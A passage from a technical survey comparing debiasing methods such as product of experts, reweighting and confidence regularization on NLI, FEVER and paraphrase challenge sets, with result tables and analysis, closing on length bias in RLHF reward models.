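Liu and colleagues got a much worse result with three biases. Their bias-only models were an overlap classifier, a RoBERTa model that reads only the hypothesis, and a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two sentences. The length classifier was right on 41.3% of held-out MNLI examples, about six points better than always guessing the most common label. They merged the three models by multiplying the example weights (1 − b_y) together and, separately, by joint PoE. They also trained three separate main models, one reweighted against each bias, and combined their predictions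 at test time.

The last column is the hard subset of MNLI that breaks common word patterns.

| Training method for BERT | MNLI | HANS | Hard subset (patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| Reweighting, overlap | 84.2 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Reweighting, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 65.7 | 74.7 |
| Reweighting, sentence length | 80.3 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 84.0 | 54.6 | 71.7 |
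| All three, joint PoE | 81.2 | 61.5 | 70.4 |
| Three separate models combined | 84.5 | 72.5 | 73.9 |

Removing one bias worsened performance on others. Reweighting against overlap lowered accuracy on the hard subset by 3.3 points, which is only about a dozen answers because the subset has about 370 examples. Reweighting against sentence length lowered HANS accuracy by 6.9 points. Both ways of merging the biases into one main model gave lower HANS accuracy than ordinary training, even though the overlap classifier alone had raised it.

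Only the three separate models kept the gains, but the developer has to run all three at test time, which loses a main advantage of the recipe. Combining several models usually improves accuracy even without debiasing, so some of the 72.5% on HANS may not come from debiasing.

The length classifier is the most likely reason joint PoE failed here but worked for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, because training against it alone did the most damage. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment without it. A weak cue like sentence length may not be worth including when the main model barely relies on it.

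Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict with negation. PoE with a BERT-tiny model trained only on examples with negated hypotheses lowered HANS accuracy from 63.1% to 59.9%, while the two overlap cues raised it to 65.4% and 63.7%. HANS contains no examples of the negation cue, so the training could not have helped there. It may have hurt because negated hypotheses are useful evidence against the overlap rule. "The man is not sleeping" repeats almost every word of "The man is sleeping" and contradicts it. When the bias-only model detects the negation, the main model learns almost nothing from this example, so it gets less evidence that similar sentences can contradict each other. The drop may also be partly noise, since ordinary training has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Zhao and colleagues leave conflicts between biases to future work.

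A developer who trains against one cue should also test the model on challenge sets for the other known cues, because performance can improve on the targeted set while getting worse elsewhere.

Most challenge sets isolate one cue, but an ordinary sentence pair may contain several. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) introduces MB-Ben, an NLI benchmark in which every example contains several simple biases that all point the same way. The biases were added by hand and are of types identified in earlier NLI research. All the large language models tested did worse as the number of added biases grew, and they performed significantly worse than on a benchmark with only one bias per example. So familiar cues still mislead models much larger than BERT when they occur together. The benchmark measures how sensitive models are to cues in the test input, not whether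 training with several bias-only models would reduce that sensitivity. The main evidence on that question is still the BERT experiments, which disagree with each other.

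## Why accuracy on ordinary test data falls

Training against a known bias often lowers accuracy on ordinary held-out data. Each cell in the table gives BERT-base's in-distribution accuracy, followed by its accuracy on the challenge set for the targeted bias.

| Training method | MNLI / HANS, overlap (Clark and colleagues) | MNLI / HANS, overlap (Utama and colleagues) | MNLI / MNLI hard, hypothesis-only (Utama and colleagues) | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric, claim-only (Utama and colleagues) | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric, claim-only (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) |
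|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 / 62.4 | 84.3 / 61.1 | 84.3 / 76.8 | 85.8 / 57.9 | 86.0 / 56.5 |
| PoE | 83.0 / 67.9 | 82.8 / 69.2 | 83.5 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 61.7 | 86.5 / 66.3 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 / 69.2 | – | – | 85.5 / 61.7 | 83.1 / 64.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 64.9 | 80.5 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 60.4 | – |
| Confidence regularization | – | 84.3 / 69.1 | 84.6 / 78.3 | 86.4 / 60.5 | – |

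The reweighting row covers three schemes: the weight 1 − b_y in the first column, Schuster and colleagues' phrase-balancing weights in the fourth, and debiased focal loss in the last. Utama and colleagues ran learned-mixin with its entropy penalty, but the figures from Clark and colleagues are for runs without it.

PoE lowers accuracy on MNLI by 0.8 to 1.5 points. A larger loss does not reliably come with a larger gain on the hard split. When trained against hypothesis cues, learned-mixin lost 3.8 points on MNLI and gained 2.4 on the hard split, while PoE lost 0.8 and gained 3.0. Confidence regularization did not lower MNLI accuracy in any of these comparisons.

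### The disagreement over FEVER

PoE lowered ordinary FEVER accuracy by 2.5 points in one study and raised it by 0.5 in the other. Further studies found changes outside this range. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a BERT with only 4 million parameters as the bias-only model. It receives the whole input, and the researchers don't specify the bias. They rely on such a small model learning mostly surface cues.

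| Study | Bias-only model | Ordinary training | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | very small BERT, whole input | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Xiong and colleagues | claim only | 87.1% | 84.0% |
| Utama and colleagues | claim only | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | claim only, trained jointly | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | claim only | 86.1% | 90.3% |

Chance differences between runs are too small to explain the drop in accuracy. The standard deviation across runs was 0.3 points for Utama and colleagues' PoE model and 0.4 points for Zhao and colleagues' PoE model.

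Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a PoE score of 86.46%, but Sanh and colleagues reprint it as 84.46%, which would turn the small gain into a loss of 1.5 points. The error may be in the reprint, because Sanh and colleagues also give that PoE model 33.3% on the HANS non-entailments, where the three original figures average 36.6%.

Joint training is another possible explanation, since its correction is weak early on. The MNLI results fit this. Joint PoE against overlap bias lost only 0.3 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 4.4 on HANS, both less than the two-stage versions in the first table. The FEVER results do not fit, because joint PoE gained 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric, far more than the two-stage version's 3.8. Debiased focal loss, trained jointly with the same kind of bias-only model, also lost 2.9 points of ordinary accuracy.

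The most likely reason is that the bias-only model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. When Xiong and colleagues calibrated their claim-only model, PoE recovered all three points of accuracy it had lost, a change as large as most of the disagreement between reported results. FEVER's results are especially sensitive to calibration because its label frequencies differ between the training and development sets. MNLI's labels are balanced, so it gives a clearer measure of how much debiasing lowers accuracy.

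### What the cue is worth on ordinary data

The simplest explanation for the loss is that the cue helps predict the correct answer on ordinary test data, so a model that ignores it gets fewer answers right. Clark and colleagues call the loss unsurprising for this reason, and He and colleagues note that their method does not try to optimize accuracy on the training distribution.

The loss in accuracy depends on how much the cue helps the model predict the label once it has read everything else. If the two sentences determine the label, the cue doesn't help.

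The cue helps a great deal when the premise and hypothesis don't settle the answer. For example, when a hypothesis containing "nobody" follows a vague premise, the unbiased answer is entailment but the training distribution favors contradiction. On ordinary test data, a model that ignores the cue is right on about 10% of such examples, and one that uses it is right on about 86%. Each 1% of the test set made up of such examples therefore lowers the accuracy of a model that ignores the cue by 0.76 points, and 2% would account for the whole 1.5 points that PoE lost when trained against the overlap bias.

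On Clark and colleagues' Indicator data, the ordinary model beat the one trained with random planted tokens by about 7.5 points when the planted token was informative at test time, so even a perfectly debiased model would score about that much lower than the ordinary model.

Results on other datasets fit this explanation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other sets. On the ten that do not come from MNLI, PoE and debiased focal loss both beat ordinary training, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. On the two MNLI sets, where the cues still held because they closely resemble SNLI's, both methods matched ordinary training or fell up to 0.8 points below it. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on development data from each target set.

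### Adding the bias-only model back

Utama and colleagues trained a PoE model on MNLI against overlap, then multiplied the bias-only model's probabilities back in at test time. MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but the failure on HANS returned too. They also found that most of the accuracy that PoE lost was on examples that the bias-only model can solve.

The "nobody" examples show why both effects occur. On the vague premise, adding the bias-only model back raises the probability of contradiction, the best answer on ordinary data, from 0.25 to 0.86. In example B ("The room is empty", "Nobody is in the room"), adding it back lowers the main model's probability of entailment from 0.90 to 0.49, level with contradiction.

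This result makes it unlikely that PoE damaged the main model in general, because adding overlap features would not have repaired errors on examples that overlap can't solve. But it doesn't explain why the main model fails where overlap helps. The main model may lack a cue that has no substitute, it may never have learned the legitimate evidence in those examples, or it may predict against the cue. Adding the bias-only model back would repair all three problems, because PoE fits the ensemble of both models to the training distribution.

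A developer who knows which inputs resemble the training data could use the ensemble for those and the main model alone for the rest. Without that knowledge, the developer has to compromise, as Sanh and colleagues do by adding the ordinary cross-entropy to the PoE loss during training. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | MNLI hard |
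|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| PoE | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| PoE plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

The mixture recovered 2.0 points of the 3.2-point drop on MNLI but lost about half of the gain on non-entailments. Overall HANS accuracy hardly changed (68.8% for PoE, 67.9% for the mixture) because accuracy on entailments recovered.

### Learning less from muted examples

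Clark and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Utama and colleagues offer another explanation, that PoE effectively shrinks the training set by giving little weight to the examples that the bias-only model solves.

Weaker main models lose more accuracy, as expected if they need more examples. When He and colleagues trained models against the handcrafted features, BERT lost 2.8 points on MNLI, ESIM lost 9.2 and Decomposable Attention lost 13.4. Clark and colleagues' recurrent model lost 2.1 points with PoE and gained only 3.1 on HANS. A weaker model may also depend more on the cue, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two explanations. On SNLI, ESIM's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.3% when He and colleagues trained it against the bag-of-words classifier, which scored 81.2% by itself. The artifact alone is unlikely to explain a 26-point drop, so ESIM probably failed to learn legitimate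 evidence that the classifier already used.

For BERT on MNLI, the smaller effective training set seems to explain less of the drop in accuracy. Utama and colleagues found that their overlap model solves 12% of MNLI training examples, or about 47,000, with a confidence above 0.8, compared with 53% of the Quora question pairs. Losing most of the signal from 47,000 of 393,000 examples seems unlikely to lower a pretrained model's accuracy by 1.5 points through the reduction in data alone. The missing control is to train BERT on MNLI with a random 12% of the examples removed.

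The overlap model correctly labels almost 80% of the Quora training pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, so debiasing reduces the influence of a large share of the training data. On ordinary test pairs labeled as duplicates, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.8% with PoE and 77.5% with learned-mixin. Accuracy on non-duplicates stayed within about one percentage point of the original 92.5%.

Confidence regularization also reduced accuracy here, to 85.0% on duplicates. With two labels, a teacher probability of 0.95 and a bias weight of 0.8 give a flattened target of only 0.64, which approaches 0.5 as the bias weight rises. More than half of the training set therefore trains the main model only weakly toward either label.

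### How much is over-correction?

A main model that has learned to predict against the cue will also do badly on ordinary data, and this seems to explain much of the accuracy lost when the cue is overlap. When Xiong and colleagues made their overconfident overlap classifier less confident, PoE recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on MNLI. Accuracy on HANS did not fall, which suggests that the change did more than bring PoE closer to ordinary training.

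With hypothesis cues, by contrast, calibration slightly increased the loss in ordinary test accuracy. That loss more likely comes from giving up a useful cue or from learning less from the down-weighted examples. Learned-mixin lost 3.8 points, which is too much for these reasons to explain, since PoE lost only 0.8 with the same bias-only model and did better on the hard split. The most likely cause is the entropy penalty, which can make the correction stronger than PoE's.

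### How confidence regularization avoids the loss

Ignoring a useful cue should lower accuracy on ordinary test data, but confidence regularization does not lower it on MNLI. The method probably weakens the cue's influence on the main model without removing it, and accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability.

On the vague premise, the cue multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by 18 under ordinary training and by about 3.3 under confidence regularization. The regularized model still answers "contradiction" when the premise gives little information, so it keeps the accuracy it gains from the cue on ordinary data. But evidence for entailment now outweighs the cue if it is stronger than about 3.3 to 1, instead of 18 to 1. HANS labels are clear-cut, so weakening the cue may be enough for the model to answer based on sentence structure.

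This account implies that confidence regularization should do worse than PoE when the cue misleads and there is little other evidence. Results on the hard split of MNLI, which contains many such examples, are consistent with this, with PoE reaching 79.8% and confidence regularization 78.3%. PoE's advantage was much larger on the non-duplicates in PAWS, but the two methods tied on HANS.

Self-distillation may also hide a small loss, since it slightly raised MNLI accuracy by itself.

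### The case against discarding biased examples

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, argue that debiasing methods reduce the influence of many biased training examples unnecessarily. These methods assume that if a bias-only model can solve an example, an ordinary main model would solve it in the same way. They tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER with two kinds of bias-only model, a BERT given only the hypothesis or claim and a very small BERT given the full input.

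1. They selected the "easy" examples, which both the main model and the bias-only model classify correctly. These made up 55% to 67% of the validation data.
2. They deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the correct label's logit changed in each model, which shows how heavily the model relies on that word.
3. They computed how similar the two models' lists of changes were.
4. Two annotators judged, for 1,000 examples, whether the models had used similar evidence. The researchers used these judgments to set the similarity below which they counted the models as behaving differently.

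On MNLI, the main model relied on different words from the bias-only model in 32% of the easy examples, whichever bias-only model it was compared with. On FEVER, the share was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for the small BERT. In one MNLI example, the hypothesis-only model predicted contradiction mostly from the word "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". The models differed most often on claims that the evidence supports and least often on refuted claims, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest reducing the weight of supported claims less.

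They conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data, but they did not train a model that keeps these examples, so they have not measured the benefit of keeping them. They acknowledge that a main model that uses different words may be using a different bias.

Keeping the examples would also restore some of the training pressure to learn the cue. At the start of PoE training, the 20 "nobody" hypotheses have no net effect on the contradiction logit. If a third of the 18 contradictions went back to ordinary training, the total push on that logit from all 20 hypotheses would be +3.4, about 30% of the +11.3 under ordinary training. The main model would then learn more from those six examples, including more of the shortcut.

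### When a loss is acceptable

Whether a drop in accuracy matters depends on its cause and on where the model will be used. A model that stops relying on an annotation artifact loses accuracy only on data that contain the artifact, such as a test set written by the same crowd workers. The artifact would not have helped on text from other sources. If accuracy falls because the main model learned less, or because it predicts against the artifact, it will probably fall on new text too.

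A method that loses L points on ordinary data and gains G on the challenge set raises overall accuracy when more than L / (L + G) of inputs resemble the challenge set. With Utama and colleagues' figures, this break-even share is 16% for PoE against overlap, 21% for PoE against hypothesis cues and 61% for learned-mixin against hypothesis cues. For PoE on FEVER it is 40%. Few applications will receive 16% of inputs that resemble HANS, so PoE against overlap is hard to justify on average accuracy alone.

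Training against a bias-only model is easier to justify when errors on the rare inputs where the artifact misleads do much more harm than ordinary errors, as when a fact-checking system approves a false claim because of its wording. When the inputs will look like the training data, ordinary training or confidence regularization is the better choice. A developer who doesn't know whether they will should compare the models on labeled data from the source where the model will be used, since neither the ordinary test set nor the challenge set is a sample of that data.

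## What gains on challenge sets show

A higher score on a challenge set shows that a debiased model relies less on the cue and reasons better only if several conditions hold. The developer must not have fitted the method to the challenge set, and the gain must be larger than the chance differences between training runs. The gain must also come from telling the labels apart better, not just from giving one label less often. A model that reasons better should also do better on other datasets for the same task, and it should not have picked up a different cue.

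### Choosing settings on the test set

Clark and colleagues chose the weight of learned-mixin's entropy penalty on the test set, because ordinary held-out data favor the weakest correction.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results give an idea of how much tuning on the test set can inflate a gain. Their debiased focal loss (DFL) scored 69.3% on HANS with γ = 2, which they had fixed in advance. To compare it fairly with the penalized method, they then tried five values of γ and kept the one that scored best on HANS, γ = 3, which reached 72.0%. This added 2.7 points to a gain of 7.4.

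Selection does more damage when the test set reverses the training correlation. VQA-CP, the set of questions about images, has this reversal because its makers put all questions with the same opening words and the same answer entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows how accurate a method can be by using only this reversal. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP's test set, then on 8,000 held-out training examples. "Other" questions have answers other than yes, no or a number.

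| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, other | Test, all | Held-out training data, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, as frequent as in training | 25.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 37.6 |
| Random answers, inverse frequencies | 83.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary model, top answer struck out | 82.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Model trained against random images | 83.9 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

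Random guessing with inverted frequencies beats every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, though it uses only the first words of the question. The last row is a real training method, which penalizes the model for answering correctly when given a random image. It scores 55.4% overall, compared with 52.0% for learned-mixin with the entropy penalty, but nearly all of its gain over the ordinary model is on yes/no and number questions.

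Learned-mixin's gain follows a similar pattern. It scored 72.6% on yes/no questions. On the others, where guessing doesn't help, it scored 47.0%, only 3 points above the ordinary model. This comparison is rough because the two models come from different implementations.

The usual check on ordinary data hides the problem. The model trained against random images lost 10.5 points on data held out from its own training set, but the method appeared to lose only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced. The paper recommends testing the same model on both kinds of data and judging methods by their accuracy on the "other" questions.

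The language challenge sets differ in how easily a method can raise its score by predicting against the cue. On HANS, labeling every pair as non-entailment scores 50%, the same as labeling every pair as entailment. On FEVER-Symmetric, any rule that uses only the claim also scores 50%. But predicting against the cue raises scores on the hard splits. It also raises them on PAWS, because about 69% of its pairs are not paraphrases.

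### Chance differences between training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On HANS, all of the copies did well on the entailments, but their accuracy on the non-entailments varied widely.

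| HANS non-entailments | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis reorders words of the premise | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

On the pairs that only swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that which one a run finds depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that do well on reordered words and the copies that fail lie in separate basins of the loss, so a path between them has to cross a region where the loss is higher.

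Reordered non-entailments make up a sixth of HANS. If two runs are otherwise equal, one that gets 55% of these examples right scores about eight points higher overall than one that gets 5%. Confidence regularization also gained eight points, so comparing one debiased run with one ordinary run shows very little about whether debiasing helped.

Utama and colleagues ran every method five times for this reason. The table gives their averages and standard deviations.

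| Training method for BERT | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| PoE | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

The standard error of a five-run average is the standard deviation between runs divided by about 2.2, the square root of five. PoE's gain on HANS is about six times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But learned-mixin's half-point gain on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric could easily be due to chance, and so could most of the differences between debiasing methods. With this much variation between runs, five runs each are too few to rank two methods that are less than about three points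 apart on HANS.

HANS gives the clearest evidence on the parts where accuracy varies least between ordinary training runs. On examples whose hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, confidence regularization raised accuracy from 52.7% to 66.5%, counting both entailments and non-entailments. The best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary runs can't have scored above about 57% on these examples. On examples whose hypothesis reorders words from the premise, where accuracy varies most by chance, it rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

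### Better discrimination or a shifted threshold

A model can gain on a challenge set by learning to tell the labels apart, or merely by requiring more evidence before it predicts the label that the cue suggests. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora question pairs and tested it on PAWS, whose question pairs share nearly all their words. They reported accuracy separately for each label, so readers can check which of the two happened.

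The last column is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which I do not take from the paper but which follows from its figures:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here H is the share of duplicates that the model labels as duplicates, F is the share of non-duplicates that it labels as duplicates, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If d′ is 0, the model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair. Moving the threshold changes H and F but not d′ if the model's scores for each kind of pair are normally distributed with equal spread.

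| Training method for BERT | Duplicates right | Non-duplicates right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 9.8% | 0.57 |
| PoE | 71.0% | 49.9% | 0.55 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 69.7% | 51.7% | 0.56 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0% | 19.8% | 0.49 |

PoE gained 40 points on non-duplicates and lost 26 on duplicates, and d′ did not rise for any method. If ordinary BERT's threshold for labeling a pair a duplicate were raised until it got only 71% of the duplicates right, it should get about 51% of the non-duplicates right, which is what PoE achieved. Confidence regularization seems to have made a smaller shift of the same kind, though Utama and colleagues describe it as finding a balance between the two labels. On ordinary Quora pairs, d′ fell from 2.6 to 2.4 for both PoE and confidence regularization.

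In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues report a similar pattern in F1 scores on PAWS. The score for non-duplicates rose from 17.6 with ordinary training to between 28.7 and 69.9 across nine debiased versions. The score for duplicates was 48.7 with ordinary training and between 43.7 and 50.3 with debiasing, close to what a model would get by calling every pair a duplicate. They also gradually restored the weight of biased examples during training. The more they restored, the closer the PAWS scores came to those of ordinary training.

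The pattern on HANS is much the same. The next table gives Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results, averaged over four runs. Each cell contains accuracy on entailments, accuracy on non-entailments, and d′ in brackets.

| Training method for BERT | Reordered words | Continuous stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 / 48.9 (1.8) | 99.7 / 7.2 (1.3) | 99.0 / 20.1 (1.5) |
| PoE | 92.2 / 59.2 (1.6) | 98.6 / 14.6 (1.1) | 97.2 / 36.1 (1.6) |
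| DFL, γ = 2 | 84.8 / 71.1 (1.6) | 94.3 / 24.3 (0.9) | 90.9 / 50.2 (1.3) |

Only one of the six debiased cells has a higher d′ than ordinary training, and the difference is small. The values are rough, because d′ is very sensitive to small changes when accuracy is close to 100%, and the assumption that scores are normally distributed may be wrong. A better test would be to vary the threshold of an ordinary BERT directly and see whether it matches the debiased models.

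Debiasing may have worked even if it only shifted the threshold. Every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so a model that relies on overlap adds roughly the same amount to every pair's entailment score, and removing that amount shifts the threshold. This correction is useful because ordinary BERT predicts "entailment" far too readily on such pairs. The results are therefore consistent with the model relying less on word overlap, but they are not evidence that it has become better at using word order.

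Gains on challenge sets also don't show whether a model discounts overlap or has become reluctant to answer "entailment" in general. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues provide some evidence by correlating each model's loss on individual examples with the bias-only model's loss. The correlation was lower for the debiased models than for ordinary ones, which suggests that they share fewer of the bias-only model's mistakes and easy successes. However, a model that predicted against the cue would also have a low correlation.

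The main evidence for better discrimination comes from He and colleagues. Their F1 scores on reordered words imply that BERT with a hypothesis-only biased classifier got about 96% of the entailments and 69% of the non-entailments right, a d′ of about 2.3. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary runs got as many non-entailments right. But He and colleagues' own ordinary BERT got only about 4% of them right, less than the worst of those 100 runs, so measuring against it exaggerates the gain.

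Debiasing may do more when the training data contain some counterexamples. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training set and tested on about 10,000 others. With more pairs, ordinary BERT improved on non-duplicates and slowly got worse on duplicates. PoE exaggerated both changes, reaching 93% on non-duplicates while its accuracy on duplicates fell by up to 40%. Confidence regularization worked best with all 2,500 pairs, reaching 77.1% overall compared with 71.6% for ordinary training. Always answering "not a duplicate" would score about 69%, so ordinary training barely beat that baseline, while the regularized model had learned something about word order.

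### Transfer to other datasets

If debiasing improves reasoning, the model should also do better on datasets that nobody designed around the cue. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found the most favorable evidence when they tested SNLI-trained models on 12 other datasets. On the ten outside MNLI, BERT gained an average of 1.2 points with DFL and 1.1 with PoE. The largest gain was with PoE on SciTail, the science dataset, where accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%.

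All ten gains were positive for both methods, which would be surprising if debiasing had no effect. But the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on each dataset, and picking the best of seven values would produce small gains even if changing the strength did nothing useful. With InferSent, the weaker recurrent network, DFL beat ordinary training on 10 of the 12 datasets, and PoE beat it on 9. PoE lowered InferSent's accuracy on SciTail, the dataset where it had helped BERT most.

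Utama and colleagues' paper on unknown biases has a stricter version of the test, because it reuses the MNLI models without tuning them for each dataset. Accuracy changed as follows for confidence regularization:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Trained against overlap | Automatic bias weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
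| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |

RTE is an older series of NLI benchmarks, and the GLUE diagnostic set covers a range of linguistic phenomena. The model trained against overlap gained about eight points on HANS but only 0.4 on average across these datasets. Its two drops may be due to chance, since the table gives no measure of spread, but an improvement on HANS predicts little about other NLI data. Utama and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2020), who found that reading comprehension models debiased against a single bias did significantly worse on other datasets.

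### Moving to a cue that nobody targeted

Real datasets contain cues that nobody has found, so a researcher can't easily check whether a debiased model has switched to one of them. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore built six two-label tasks and added two cues of their own to the training data. One is a token that correlates with a label, such as "love" or "like" in place of "hate". The other is a form of overlap, such as the same opening phrase in both sentences. They trained BERT against the token cue only, so the overlap cue represented a bias that the developer doesn't know about.

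Three of the tasks use sequences of numbers. The model must compare the first numbers of two sequences, compare the sums of their first five numbers, or decide whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentences and test synonyms and antonyms, logical "and" and "or", and pronouns that require common sense to interpret.

Reliance on a cue is the share of predictions that match the label the cue suggests. The cues are independent of the true label in the data used to measure reliance, so a share of 0.5 means no reliance. Accuracy comes from a test set without either cue. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training, then for PoE, averaged over five runs.

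| Task | Targeted token cue | Hidden overlap cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Divisibility | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Logic | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0% → 93.8% |
| Common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

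PoE almost completely removed reliance on the token cue, as intended, but increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Reweighting did the same. On the common sense task, the PoE model followed the hidden cue every time and, without it, did no better than guessing. This model would score nearly perfectly on a challenge set that reversed the token cue but kept the overlap cue.

Ravichander and colleagues say that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, but the effect is less consistent for confidence regularization, which raised this reliance in three tasks and lowered it in the other three. On common sense, for example, it lowered reliance on the hidden cue from 0.73 to 0.65 but left more of the targeted cue in place (0.68).

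They then removed the hidden cue, so that the token was the only shortcut. Accuracy on divisibility and common sense stayed close to 50% with every method, because BERT could not learn these tasks even from data without shortcuts. Accuracy clearly improved only on comparing first numbers, where it rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and 95.2% with PoE, but fell to 79.6% with confidence regularization. On sums, PoE lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 69.8%. Debiasing can help when a model could learn the task but has found a shortcut, but it doesn't make a task learnable.

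Results also depend on the training data. On the synonym task, PoE and reweighting worked better with more data. With more label noise, models trained normally or with confidence regularization relied more on the token cue, while models trained with PoE, reweighting or deletion of biased examples relied more on the hidden cue. Deletion was hurt most as the cue became more frequent, because it left fewer examples to learn from.

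The planted cues are artificial, and each dataset has at most two of them, so the size of the switch could be quite different in real data. The tasks that BERT can't learn at all are also an extreme case, because the hidden cue is all the model has left to use. The researchers report that their conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT. Measuring what a model's predictions depend on is more informative here than inspecting its internal representation, because Mendelson and Belinkov found in 2021 that debiasing can make the targeted cue easier to extract from that representation.

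## Reward models and generative language models

The classifiers in the NLI, FEVER and question-pair experiments choose among two or three labels. A chatbot writes free text, so it has no short list of label probabilities to multiply by those of a bias-only model. The closest thing to a classifier in a chatbot's training is the reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well.

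Preference data contain cues too, and length is the best studied. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs in a preference dataset from Anthropic. Length does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because the language model can raise its score just by writing more. Length is also less clearly spurious than an annotation artifact, since people often want a detailed answer.

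### A product of experts for pairs of answers

Let d be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The usual training loss, the Bradley–Terry loss, is −log σ(d), where σ is the sigmoid function. This is binary cross-entropy, so each pair is a classification example. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels in d, so a cue has to be a difference between the answers.

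If a bias-only model's scores differ by e, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling gives

$$L = -\log \sigma(d + e)$$

Training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, each with a strength of 1 − σ(d + e).

Suppose someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One answer is "100 °C", and the other is a paragraph that includes the history of the thermometer. A length-only expert predicts that the longer answer will be preferred with probability 0.80, whatever the question. The table shows how strongly training still updates the main expert.

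| Answer people preferred | Main expert's probability for that answer | Push, ordinary loss | Push, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.50 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Longer | 0.80 (copies the cue) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shorter | 0.50 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Shorter | 0.20 (copies the cue) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Shorter | 0.80 (right despite the cue) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

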